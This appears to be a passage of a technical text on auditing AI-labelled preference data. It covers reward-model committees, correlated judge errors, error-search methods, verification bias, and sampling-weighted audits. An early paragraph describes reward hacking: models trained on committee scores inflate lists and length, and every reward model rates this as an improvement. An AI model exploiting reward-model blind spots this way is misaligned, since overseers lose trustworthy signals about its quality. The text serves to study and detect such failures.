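In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether committees of reward models avoid shared mistakes. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data that resembled the training data.

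The models differed much more when the researchers used them to choose among new responses. A language model wrote many summaries of each Reddit post, and a committee of five reward models picked the one with the highest average score. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with an unselected one from the same language model. The chosen summary won 90% of the time if the committee members were pretrained separately and 87.3% if they differed only in fine-tuning. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average.

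Separate pretraining helps because a model learns most of its representations of text during pretraining. Changing the pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the sample of text that the model reads. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed start from the same learned representations, so they tend to overrate the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this when they used one reward model to select the highest-scoring response from a set. Other reward models built on the same pretrained copy also scored that response too high, while those built on different copies scored it much lower.

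Even the separately pretrained committees shared some mistakes, which became obvious when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to train language models. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but roughly 50% of the models' answers after training on the committee's scores. Summaries became twice as long, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the committee scored these changes as improvements. The researchers suggest that committees estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but poorly for responses unlike the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

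The choice of evaluator mattered for the same reason. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the committees, and its evaluations showed less of this damage than those of PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on that data. A developer who checks labels using only models trained on them may miss errors that an outside model would reveal.

Few developers can pretrain five models, but many can now combine public models from different companies, which differ in more than a random seed. It isn't clear how much this helps. The models in the Colombian law test grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. On medical questions, however, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't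 Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, estimated correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

Asking one model many times is a much poorer substitute for asking different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from the same model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the cut would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, increased the spread of answers more than fourfold but changed the error of ten combined answers by at most about 1%. Disagreement created this way adds noise to a routing score without helping to locate the errors.

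Letting models discuss a question makes routing worse, because discussion removes disagreement that would have sent mistakes to an expert. After three rounds in which models answered and then saw one another's answers, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared had barely changed. Developers who use disagreement as a signal should therefore record each model's judgement before the models see one another's answers.

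### When a more varied committee helps

Turkmen and colleagues derived a limit on what a committee can achieve. In their model, each member's chance of error depends partly on a difficulty that affects every member and partly on noise of its own. If all members have accuracy α and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the error rate of an unlimited number of members, combined in the best possible way, is

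Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For members that are 80% accurate, the limit is 17% when ρ is 0.8, 13% when ρ is 0.55 and 10% when ρ is 0.45. At the highest of these correlations, even an infinite committee would improve on one model by only three percentage points. Moving from correlations typical of one family to those typical of different families is worth more than adding any number of similar members.

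The gains were smaller in practice. Turkmen and colleagues turned the medical questions into true-or-false ones, which, like preference pairs, have only two answers. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had a combined error rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for five models chosen for both accuracy and the new information each one added. In one of the runs, the best model alone had an error rate of 16.9%, so the other four in the most accurate group seem to have contributed almost nothing. On a test of general knowledge, choosing four models the second way lowered the error rate from 15.0% to 14.4%.

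Using a variety of models helped only when the models were also good. A rule that put more weight on avoiding similar predictions picked several weak models, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The better rule needed thousands of questions with known answers to estimate how the models' errors overlapped. A developer with 1,000 expert reviews would get much rougher estimates.

Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each consisted of copies of one of those models. But the mixture was not reliably better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model overall.

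These studies measured the accuracy of the combined answer, but a model that doesn't make a vote more accurate can still help find errors. Suppose the five models in the table, in the case where 10% of pairs fool them all, are joined by a sixth that is wrong on 30% of pairs and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. It can't change the majority where the five agree, but it disagrees with them on 700 of the 1,000 pairs they all get wrong and on about 1,500 of the 5,000 they all get right. If experts reviewed only these 2,200 pairs, 32% of the labels they reviewed would be wrong, compared with 17% of all unanimous labels.

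It is hard to find a model whose errors are unrelated to the committee's, since every study above found some overlap. A developer can test a candidate by having it score pairs that experts have already corrected and counting how often it disagrees with the committee's mistakes.

### Searching among the confident labels

Even the models in a varied committee sometimes all agree on a wrong label. Low confidence won't always reveal these errors either, since Xu and colleagues found that on deception tasks an AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Several methods therefore search for errors among labels that appear correct.

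| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and bandit | Confident labels, features of each item, a review budget | Wrong labels and the groups where they cluster | Scattered errors, and errors that the features don't describe |
| Coverage-based search | The same, plus a measure of similarity | Errors of different kinds | Many of the most confident errors |
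| Adversarial distance | Items, and a model that will score altered copies | Items whose prediction changes unusually easily | Errors on which the prediction is stable |
| Rule checks | Rules that people write | Items that break a rule | Errors that no rule describes |
| Rewards for finding failures | People, payment and access to the model | New examples of failure | Failures that nobody thinks to try |
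| Probes | A model's internal activity, and items with known answers | An estimated chance of error for each item | Errors that look like correct answers inside the model |

The first algorithm for this problem, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, assumes that confident errors cluster. It takes the items that a model has put in one class with at least 65% confidence and divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as images that contain a certain patch of colour. An expert first checks one item from every group. A multi-armed bandit algorithm then repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks, and the expert labels a random item from that group.

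In the cat and dog example, the search kept checking white and brown dogs but soon largely stopped checking white cats. Errors were also more concentrated in the algorithm's groups than in random groups of the same sizes. The researchers reported regret, which is the reward lost compared with always checking the best group, so the results don't show what share of the errors the search found.

The same search could work on preference pairs if the developer chose the right features. In the running example, 550 wrong labels remain among 9,000 unflagged pairs. Suppose the label favours a much longer response in 600 of these pairs, and 240 of those labels are wrong. A search that groups pairs by difference in length would soon find this group, where 40% of reviews would turn up an error, compared with about 6% across all unflagged pairs. If the developer grouped pairs only by topic, the same errors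 would be spread over every group, and the search would do no better than reviewing pairs at random.

Bansal and Weld introduced coverage-based search in 2018 because a bandit algorithm can use all its checks on near-copies of one error. Their method scores a set of discovered errors by how well the set covers the data. For each item, it multiplies the model's confidence by the item's similarity to the nearest known error, then adds up the results. It next checks the item expected to increase this total the most. As with BAL-PM, a developer cleaning a dataset would still have to correct the near-copies.

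Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a flaw in this method: it rewards errors that lie near confident predictions, even if the model was unsure about the errors themselves. On all four of their datasets, checking the items the model was least confident about achieved more coverage than the search designed to maximise it.

They also pointed out that finding some errors is unremarkable, because predictions made with 70% confidence should be wrong 30% of the time. They proposed a better measure of yield:

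discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the items checked

If an expert checks 20 items on which the model is 95% confident, one error is expected. If the expert finds four, the ratio of found to expected errors is 4. Maurer and Bennette's own search gives larger rewards for errors made with more confidence and also favours errors that are spread out. On cat and dog pictures, its typical ratio was 1.2 times that of coverage-based search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On two sets of film sentences, where the model was overconfident mainly at low confidence, all the methods did about equally well.

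In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) looked for predictions that are easier to change than their confidence suggests. For each picture, an algorithm finds a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier switch its answer, then compares the size of that change with the usual size for predictions of the same confidence. The expert checks the pictures that needed unusually little change, because the classifier may have relied on a fragile cue such as the colour of the background.

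After 20 checks on the cat and dog pictures, this search had found four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied. After 50 checks, the ratio was still above 2, while the ratios for the bandit and coverage-based searches stayed close to 1. The falling ratio suggests that the method finds a few suspicious items quickly but is less suited to a long search. Checking the pictures on which the classifier was least confident found more errors in total, but errors were expected among those pictures.

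*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other kinds of data by training a second model to imitate the classifier and using that second model to find the changes. The ratio was about 2 for recorded speech sounds and about 1 for film sentences, on which the classifier showed little overconfidence. For the sentences, the algorithm altered ten numbers that summarised the words, not the words themselves. The researchers expect the method to do worse on data with many more features. In preference pairs, changing a few words in a response can also change which response is better, so a developer would need rewordings that keep the meaning the same.

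Researchers have tested these searches on decision trees, small image networks and other simple classifiers, mostly with training data they had biased on purpose. The tests are useful demonstrations, but they give little idea of how many wrong labels the searches would find in preference pairs labelled by a language model. The more recent work on language models measures how often the models' errors overlap and doesn't test these searches.

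In a rule check, also called a model assertion, an engineer writes a condition that correct labels should meet, and software lists the items that break it. Rule checks don't use confidence, so they work just as well on unanimous labels. For example, code that fails its tests should not be labeled better than code that passes them, and a judge should choose the same response when the order of the two is swapped. Labels comparing three responses to one prompt should be consistent with some ranking of the three.

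The last rule is a sensible check, but it can miss many errors. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, so that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If the third label is wrong, the labels form a circle and the check fails. If the first or second label is wrong, the labels still fit a ranking, but the wrong one. The rule therefore catches only one of the three single errors, and even then it doesn't show which label to correct. A judge that always prefers the longest response will pass every time, because its labels will form a consistent ranking.

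People can find failures that no engineer thought to write a rule for. In Beat the Machine, a game that Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described in 2015, players submitted web addresses they expected a hate-speech classifier to get wrong. As Maurer and Bennette describe it, the game paid players for mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence, and its scoring encouraged variety. For preference data, players could write pairs in which the committee would confidently choose the worse response. This would produce new examples without correcting existing labels, so the developer would still have to search the dataset for similar pairs. The number of failures players find also depends on the payment and their skill, so it is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

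A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's choice is wrong from its activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a pair. These may contain information that the model's final answer leaves out. A developer trains the probe on activations recorded for pairs with known correct labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* explores such probes for routing, but it does not show how many shared labelling errors they would find. A probe can succeed only if the activations differ between right and wrong choices. The training examples also need to include confident errors, which are the hardest to collect, and their labels must come from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

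### Why a search cannot give the error rate

A good search checks items that are more likely than average to be wrong, so the share of errors among them can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. Suppose the developer in the running example has experts review 200 of the 9,000 unflagged pairs. They first review 50 random pairs and find about 3 errors. The search then shifts to long responses, and the experts find 60 errors in the other 150 pairs. That makes 63 wrong labels out of 200, or 31.5%. Applying that rate to all 9,000 pairs would give an estimate of about 2,800 errors, when there are only 550.

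A search can also make the labels look better than they are. If the developer grouped pairs by topic and the experts happened to review topics with few errors, they might find only 5 errors in 200 reviews. That could mean errors are rare, or that they are concentrated in topics the experts didn't check. The developer can't tell which without knowing how the checked pairs differ from the rest.

The discovery ratio has the same limitation. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio for a random sample is above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. The proof doesn't apply to items selected by a search. Even a well-calibrated model makes some errors at 95% confidence, and a search that is good at finding them will produce a high ratio.

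The search confirmed 63 errors, so the original labels contained at least that many. It also showed the developer where to look next. Correcting the wrong labels among the 600 in the long-response group would remove 240 errors. To estimate how many errors remain, the developer needs a random audit in which every unflagged pair has a known chance of selection.

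## Auditing the items that experts never see

Experts who review only flagged pairs can't tell how many errors the routing rule missed. In the running example, they find 450 wrong labels among the 1,000 flagged pairs. The rule's error recall is 90% if 50 more wrong labels remain among the 9,000 unflagged pairs, but 18% if 2,000 remain, and the experts' findings would be the same in both cases. Jain and colleagues could count the errors among the AI verdicts they accepted, but only because fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence. Medicine and law have long had the same problem, and their solutions also work for preference pairs.

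### Patients who never have a biopsy

When a cancer scan looks abnormal, doctors usually recommend a biopsy to find out whether disease is present. Few patients with normal scans have one. A study that counts only biopsied patients therefore misses most of the cancers that the scan missed, which makes the scan look too good at finding cancer. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients:

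| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 (67%) | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies each group's cancer rate to all the patients in that group, including those who had no biopsy. This gives about 117 cancers, of which the scan caught 67, or 57%. Doctors call this share sensitivity, and it is equivalent to error recall.

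The correction assumes that biopsied patients resemble the other patients with the same scan result. This may be false if doctors order biopsies after normal scans mainly for patients with worrying symptoms. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing unflagged pairs at random.

The corrected figure also depends on very few cases. The estimated sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study that found no missed cases and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

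Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns of a related problem, in which a test looks too accurate because researchers check its positive results with a better method than its negative ones. A developer would make this mistake by having experts check flagged pairs and an AI judge check the rest.

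### Documents that nobody reads

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side has requested. Lawyers often use software that ranks documents by predicted relevance, and they read from the top until few relevant ones turn up. They can badly misjudge when to stop. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 study in which experienced searchers stopped when they thought they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found 20%.

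Lawyers use an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain. The test is sound for that purpose, but lawyers also use it to calculate the recall of the whole review, a calculation that assumes the first readers made no mistakes.

An invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much a blind audit can change a recall estimate. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. A blind check of all three groups then finds that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that reviewers wrongly rejected another 300,000. Including the 80,000 unread documents, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or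 37%.

The gap can also be large in real cases. O'Halloran and colleagues had barristers search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit and measured one software tool's recall with both an elusion test and a blind sample of all the groups. ACEDS reports that recall on one set of requests was 94% by the elusion test and 65% by the blind sample. On another set, it was 91% and 55%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a 24-person team's recall was 100% by the elusion test but 64% by a blind expert check of 1,000 random documents from the whole collection.

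Experts can also mislabel the pairs they review. If they mislabel 10% of the 1,000 flagged pairs, an audit of only the unflagged pairs would miss those 100 errors. A second expert should therefore recheck a random sample of the flagged pairs as well.

### What 300 random reviews can show

Suppose experts review 300 random pairs from the 9,000 unflagged ones, without seeing the recorded labels, and find 18 wrong labels. Assume for now that the experts are always right. The estimated error rate among unflagged pairs is then 6%, or 540 wrong labels, with a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 9.3%, or roughly 345 to 835 wrong labels. Together with the 450 errors in the flagged pairs, this interval puts error recall between 35% and 57%. The range is wide, but it excludes both the 90% and the 18% in the opening example.

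Some labels may still be wrong even if the experts find no errors in a random sample of 300. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that all 300 are correct is about (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the labels, or 90, are wrong. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after n random checks with no errors is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews without an error.

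An audit's precision depends mainly on the number of reviews and hardly on the dataset's size. Auditing 300 pairs gives nearly the same interval for 9 million pairs as for 9,000. Developers should therefore choose a number of reviews instead of a percentage. A check of under 0.1% of the data, as in RLTHF, is too small for 10,000 pairs but would be ample for 40 million.

A random audit can also suggest where to search for wrong labels. In the running example, about 20 of the 300 audited pairs would come from the 600 in which the label favours a much longer response, and about 8 of those 20 would have wrong labels. The other 280 or so would have about 10 wrong labels.

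### Unequal chances of review

A weighted count of the errors gives the same estimate. Each unflagged pair had a 1 in 30 chance of review, so each error found there counts as 30. Experts reviewed every flagged pair, so each error there counts once. The estimated total is 450 + 18 × 30 = 990, close to the true 1,000.

The chances don't have to be equal within a group. If π_i is the chance that an expert reviews pair i, then

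estimated wrong labels = sum of 1/π_i over the reviewed pairs whose labels are wrong

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the total number of wrong labels by counting each one found in review as 1 divided by its chance of being reviewed. A wrong label with a 1 in 4 chance of review adds 4 to the total a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average whatever chances the developer sets, as long as they are known and none is zero.

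*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) uses these weights to train models. Its algorithm gives each arriving item a probability p of being labeled, then makes a random draw with that probability. If the item is selected, it is labeled and given a weight of 1/p in training. Weighting can't correct for reviewing only the 1,000 most suspicious pairs, because the other 9,000 have no chance of review.

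Weights would also have corrected the misleading total from the targeted search. Suppose experts review 150 random pairs from the 600 with much longer preferred responses and 150 from the other 8,400. Each reviewed pair then represents 4 pairs in the first group and 56 in the second, so those are the weights. If the experts find 60 errors in the first group and 6 in the second, the estimated total is 60 × 4 + 6 × 56 = 576. Without weights, 66 errors in 300 reviews would give an estimate of 1,980.

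Every pair should have a minimum chance of review, so that no single wrong label can shift the error estimate too much. If experts review a pair that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen and find its label wrong, that pair alone adds 1,000 errors to the estimate.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) examines what happens when the weights are left out. The bias from actively choosing items can help when training neural networks, although it harms simpler models such as linear regression. Developers may therefore reasonably omit the weights in training, but not when estimating an error rate. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this bias from the one that comes from testing a model on its own training data. Weights don't correct that second bias, so if the developer retrains the committee on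 audited pairs, the next audit needs new ones.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies weighting to model evaluation. The method selects the test items whose labels should reveal most about a model's performance, then uses weights to remove the bias this selection creates. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation required by guiding the selection with a second model, which can be smaller than the one under test and doesn't need retraining as labels arrive. In a label audit, a second model would have to predict where the recorded labels are wrong, which is hardest for confident errors.

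### Adding model predictions to the audit

Prediction-powered inference uses model predictions for every item to make an estimate from a small human sample more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that, for a label audit, becomes

estimated error rate = λ × (average prediction for unaudited pairs) + average of (z − λ × prediction) for audited pairs

Here z is 1 if the expert finds the label wrong and 0 otherwise, the prediction is a model's estimated chance that the label is wrong, and λ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose λ is 1 and the predictions average 3.0% for the unaudited pairs and 3.2% for the 300 audited ones. If experts find 6.0% of the audited labels wrong, the estimate is 3.0% + (6.0% − 3.2%) = 5.8%. This is slightly below 6.0% because the audited pairs happened to be slightly riskier than average.

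For any λ fixed in advance, the result is correct on average even if the predictions are badly biased. But the gain in precision depends on the correlation between the predictions and the errors. With many unaudited pairs and the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by about half, as doubling the number of reviews would. A correlation of 0.2, which seems more realistic when the models assign high probability to the wrong labels, cuts it by only 4%.

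Active statistical inference also uses the predictions to decide which items people should label, then applies inverse weights. According to *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), Zrnic and Candès introduced this approach in 2024, and Gligorić and colleagues later used language models' reported confidence in their own answers to choose the items.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this audit to preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The paper estimates how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same answer as people, which was about 62% of the time. Three cheaper AI judges helped decide which comparisons to audit, and every comparison had a minimum chance of selection. The method needed about 870 human labels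 to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the next-best method.

These intervals are "anytime-valid", so developers can check the results after every label and stop once the interval is narrow enough. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated checking raises the chance of stopping on a misleading result. Anytime-valid intervals require more labels, however. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once would need about 360 random labels for an interval of the same width.

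Gao, Hu and colleagues also ran simulations that varied only the rule for choosing audits. Their rule, which gave more audits to items whose human label was hardest to predict, needed 10% fewer labels than uniform random auditing. Choosing items on which the AI judges were uncertain did about as well as uniform auditing, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse. Disagreement can therefore be a poor way to choose an audit sample even when it is useful for finding errors. When disagreement determines the audits, items on which the judges agree have a low chance of review, so the few errors found among them carry large weights and make the estimate unstable.

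In another simulation, all the judges failed together on about 8% of items. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended, because their validity depends on choosing the audited items at random, not on the judges' accuracy. The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of items stays the same.

A developer can also use an audit to set the routing threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) starts with a random sample of items that experts have labelled. For each possible threshold, the method uses this sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors that would remain if experts labelled every item above the threshold. It then chooses a threshold that keeps this limit within a target. This limits errors across the whole dataset, whereas Jung and colleagues guarantee the agreement rate among accepted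 labels.

On three text datasets with labels from GPT-4o, the method met a 5% error target. When experts labelled every item on which GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was at least 10%, the error was 10.1% on one dataset and 7.1% on another. A cutoff of 5% met the target on all three but sometimes had experts label more items than necessary, including 97% of one dataset. The method's guarantee still required experts to label 72% to 86% of the items. In the running example, 5.5% of all labels are still wrong after 1,000 perfect reviews, so meeting a 5% target would take more reviews or a better ranking.

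### Rare and severe errors

A random audit measures the overall error rate well but can easily miss a small group of dangerous errors. Suppose 200 of the unflagged pairs concern drug doses and 10 of their labels are wrong. An audit of 300 random pairs would include about seven of these and miss all 10 errors 71% of the time.

Stratifying means dividing the pairs into groups, for example by topic, confidence or possible harm, and sampling each group separately. If the developer spends 100 of the 300 reviews on drug doses, the chance of missing all 10 errors falls below one in a thousand. But that leaves only 200 reviews for the other 8,800 pairs, which widens the interval for the overall total by about 20%. Restoring the original precision would take about 90 more reviews, which would cost $360 to $2,880 at the lawyers' rates.

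Stratifying can also make the overall estimate more precise. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. For labels that are either right or wrong, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Here are three ways to divide 300 reviews between the pairs with much longer preferred responses and the rest:

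| Audit | Longer preferred response | Other pairs | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 20 | About 280 | 122 |
| Equal split | 150 | 150 | 130 |
| Neyman allocation | 47 | 253 | 106 |

A simple random audit would need nearly 400 reviews to match the last row. The equal split gives a slightly worse estimate of the total than simple random sampling, but a much better estimate for the group with longer responses. If errors in one group do ten times as much harm, the developer can multiply that group's share by ten before dividing up the reviews.

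The developer doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Neyman allocation needs rough estimates from a small first sample or a model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates this allocation for tests of generated answers without training another model, and came close to the ideal allocation on several benchmarks. Poor estimates make the audit less precise but don't bias it, as long as the developer samples every group at random and weights the results correctly.

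Guaranteeing a separate error limit for every group adds the most work to an audit. Showing that a large group's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 reviews without an error, so ten large topics would need 3,000. Separate limits make sense only for the few topics where a single error could do serious harm.

### When the expert is wrong

Mistakes by experts usually inflate the estimated error rate, because an audit contains far more right labels to overturn than wrong ones to miss. Let p be the true error rate, e the expert's error rate and a the share of labels that the expert marks as wrong. If the expert is equally likely to err on right and wrong labels, then

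a = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With a true rate of 6.1% and a 3% expert error rate, the audit would show 8.7%. Among 300 pairs, the expert would mark about 26 labels as wrong, and about 8 of them would be right. Rearranging the formula removes the effect on average:

p = (a − e)/(1 − 2e)

For an observed 8.7%, this gives 6.1% again. The formula is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses to correct the scores of AI judges. The general version has separate error rates for the two kinds of mistake:

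p = (a + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the chance that the expert overturns a wrong label, and q₀ is the chance that the expert confirms a right one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)². If an expert erred on a quarter of each kind of label, the standard error would be twice that of a perfect expert who marked the same share of labels as wrong.

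In practice, the developer rarely knows e precisely. Suppose experts also judge 100 planted pairs with known answers and get 3 wrong. The 95% interval for their error rate is about 1% to 8.5%. For an observed 8.7%, the formula gives 7.8% at the lower limit and about 0.2% at the upper, a range too wide to be much use.

It would be better to have a second expert judge the 26 disputed pairs, mixed with some that the first expert confirmed so that the second can't guess which are in doubt. If the experts' mistakes are independent and each is wrong 3% of the time, both would mark about 17 or 18 labels as wrong, and fewer than one of those labels would actually be correct. The estimate would then be 5.8%, and getting it would take perhaps 50 more reviews.

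Neither remedy works if the expert shares the bias behind the recorded label. An expert who also prefers longer answers, for example, will confirm many of the AI judge's mistakes, so the audit will find too few errors. When a pair is ambiguous, two experts may overturn a label that others would defend, so the developer should report ambiguous pairs separately.

Expert answers can also change. In the Redgrave study, the expert marked 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant. After seeing the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether AI reasoning could have changed his mind about the original 73, or whether he had been corrected or merely persuaded. To prevent this influence, experts should give their audit answers before they see any AI reasoning, and a second expert should settle disputes without seeing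 it either.

### An audit protocol

Courts have already written detailed audit rules for document review, and they adapt well to labels. The United States District Court in northern Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), required a blind expert check of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that they had not read. The sample was to be combined so that the expert couldn't tell which group a document came from. A protocol for preference labels could run as follows:

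1. Before looking at any results, set the highest acceptable unflagged error rate, with stricter limits for high-harm topics. Use these limits to choose the number of reviews.
2. Draw the audit sample at random and record each pair's chance of selection. Make sure that no unflagged pair has a chance of zero.
3. Put the flagged pairs, the audit pairs and some planted pairs into one shuffled queue. Hide the recorded label, the models' predictions and the reason each pair is there.
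4. Have a second expert independently recheck the audit labels that the first marked as wrong, along with random samples of confirmed and flagged pairs.
5. Weight each error by the inverse of its chance of review, correct for expert mistakes, and report an interval for the unflagged error rate and for error recall.
6. Compare the routing rule with random routing.
7. If the upper end of the interval is above the limit, take action and audit again with a fresh sample.

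The audit also provides a random-routing baseline without extra reviews. In the running example, the audit's estimated error rate across all 10,000 pairs is 9.9%, so 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would contain about 99 wrong labels, compared with 450 in the flagged pairs. Allowing for the audit's uncertainty, the rule finds 3.5 to 5.7 times as many errors as random selection would. Testing whether the rule produces a better model requires a separate experiment, in which randomly chosen pairs get the same number of expert reviews and the same weight in training as the flagged pairs.

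Auditing reduces the number of errors that a fixed review budget can correct. Suppose the developer uses 300 of the original 1,000 reviews for the audit, and therefore skips the 300 lowest-ranked flagged pairs, which contain 90 wrong labels. Auditing corrects about 21 errors, so the developer corrects about 70 fewer overall. That seems worthwhile to learn whether the remaining labels are usable. In a larger project, the same audit would take a much smaller share of the budget.

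Planted pairs are most useful for detecting when an expert is tired, careless or misreading the instructions. They should be as hard as the real pairs, since easy ones would make the experts look more reliable than they are. Confident model errors found in earlier searches are good candidates once a panel has agreed on the answers, because they also test whether an expert makes the same mistakes as the models.

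The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval, not to the estimate. With a limit of 5% and 300 reviews, the audit passes only if experts find seven errors or fewer. A dataset with a true error rate of 4% would fail about nine times in ten, so a developer who expects an error rate close to the limit needs a larger sample. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the United States District Court in eastern Virginia required a sample large enough to estimate recall with a margin of 3 percentage points, unless that took more than 2,500 documents from the rejected group.

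Both courts treated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but neither treated the figure as decisive. They also asked whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what was already known. In a label audit, one wrong answer about a drug dose may justify action even if the overall error rate is within the limit. If the errors cluster, the developer can search that group or rewrite the AI judge's instructions and relabel it. If they are scattered, the developer can send more pairs to experts.

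The developer should repeat the audit whenever the AI judge, the committee or the language model writing the responses changes. If only the routing rule changes and the pairs and recorded labels stay the same, the developer can reuse the old answers to estimate the new rule's error recall, as long as the developer did not use those answers to build the rule. Each reviewed pair keeps its original weight of 1 or 30, and the estimate is the total weight of the wrong labels the new rule would flag, divided by 990. For new pairs, the developer has to draw a new random sample.
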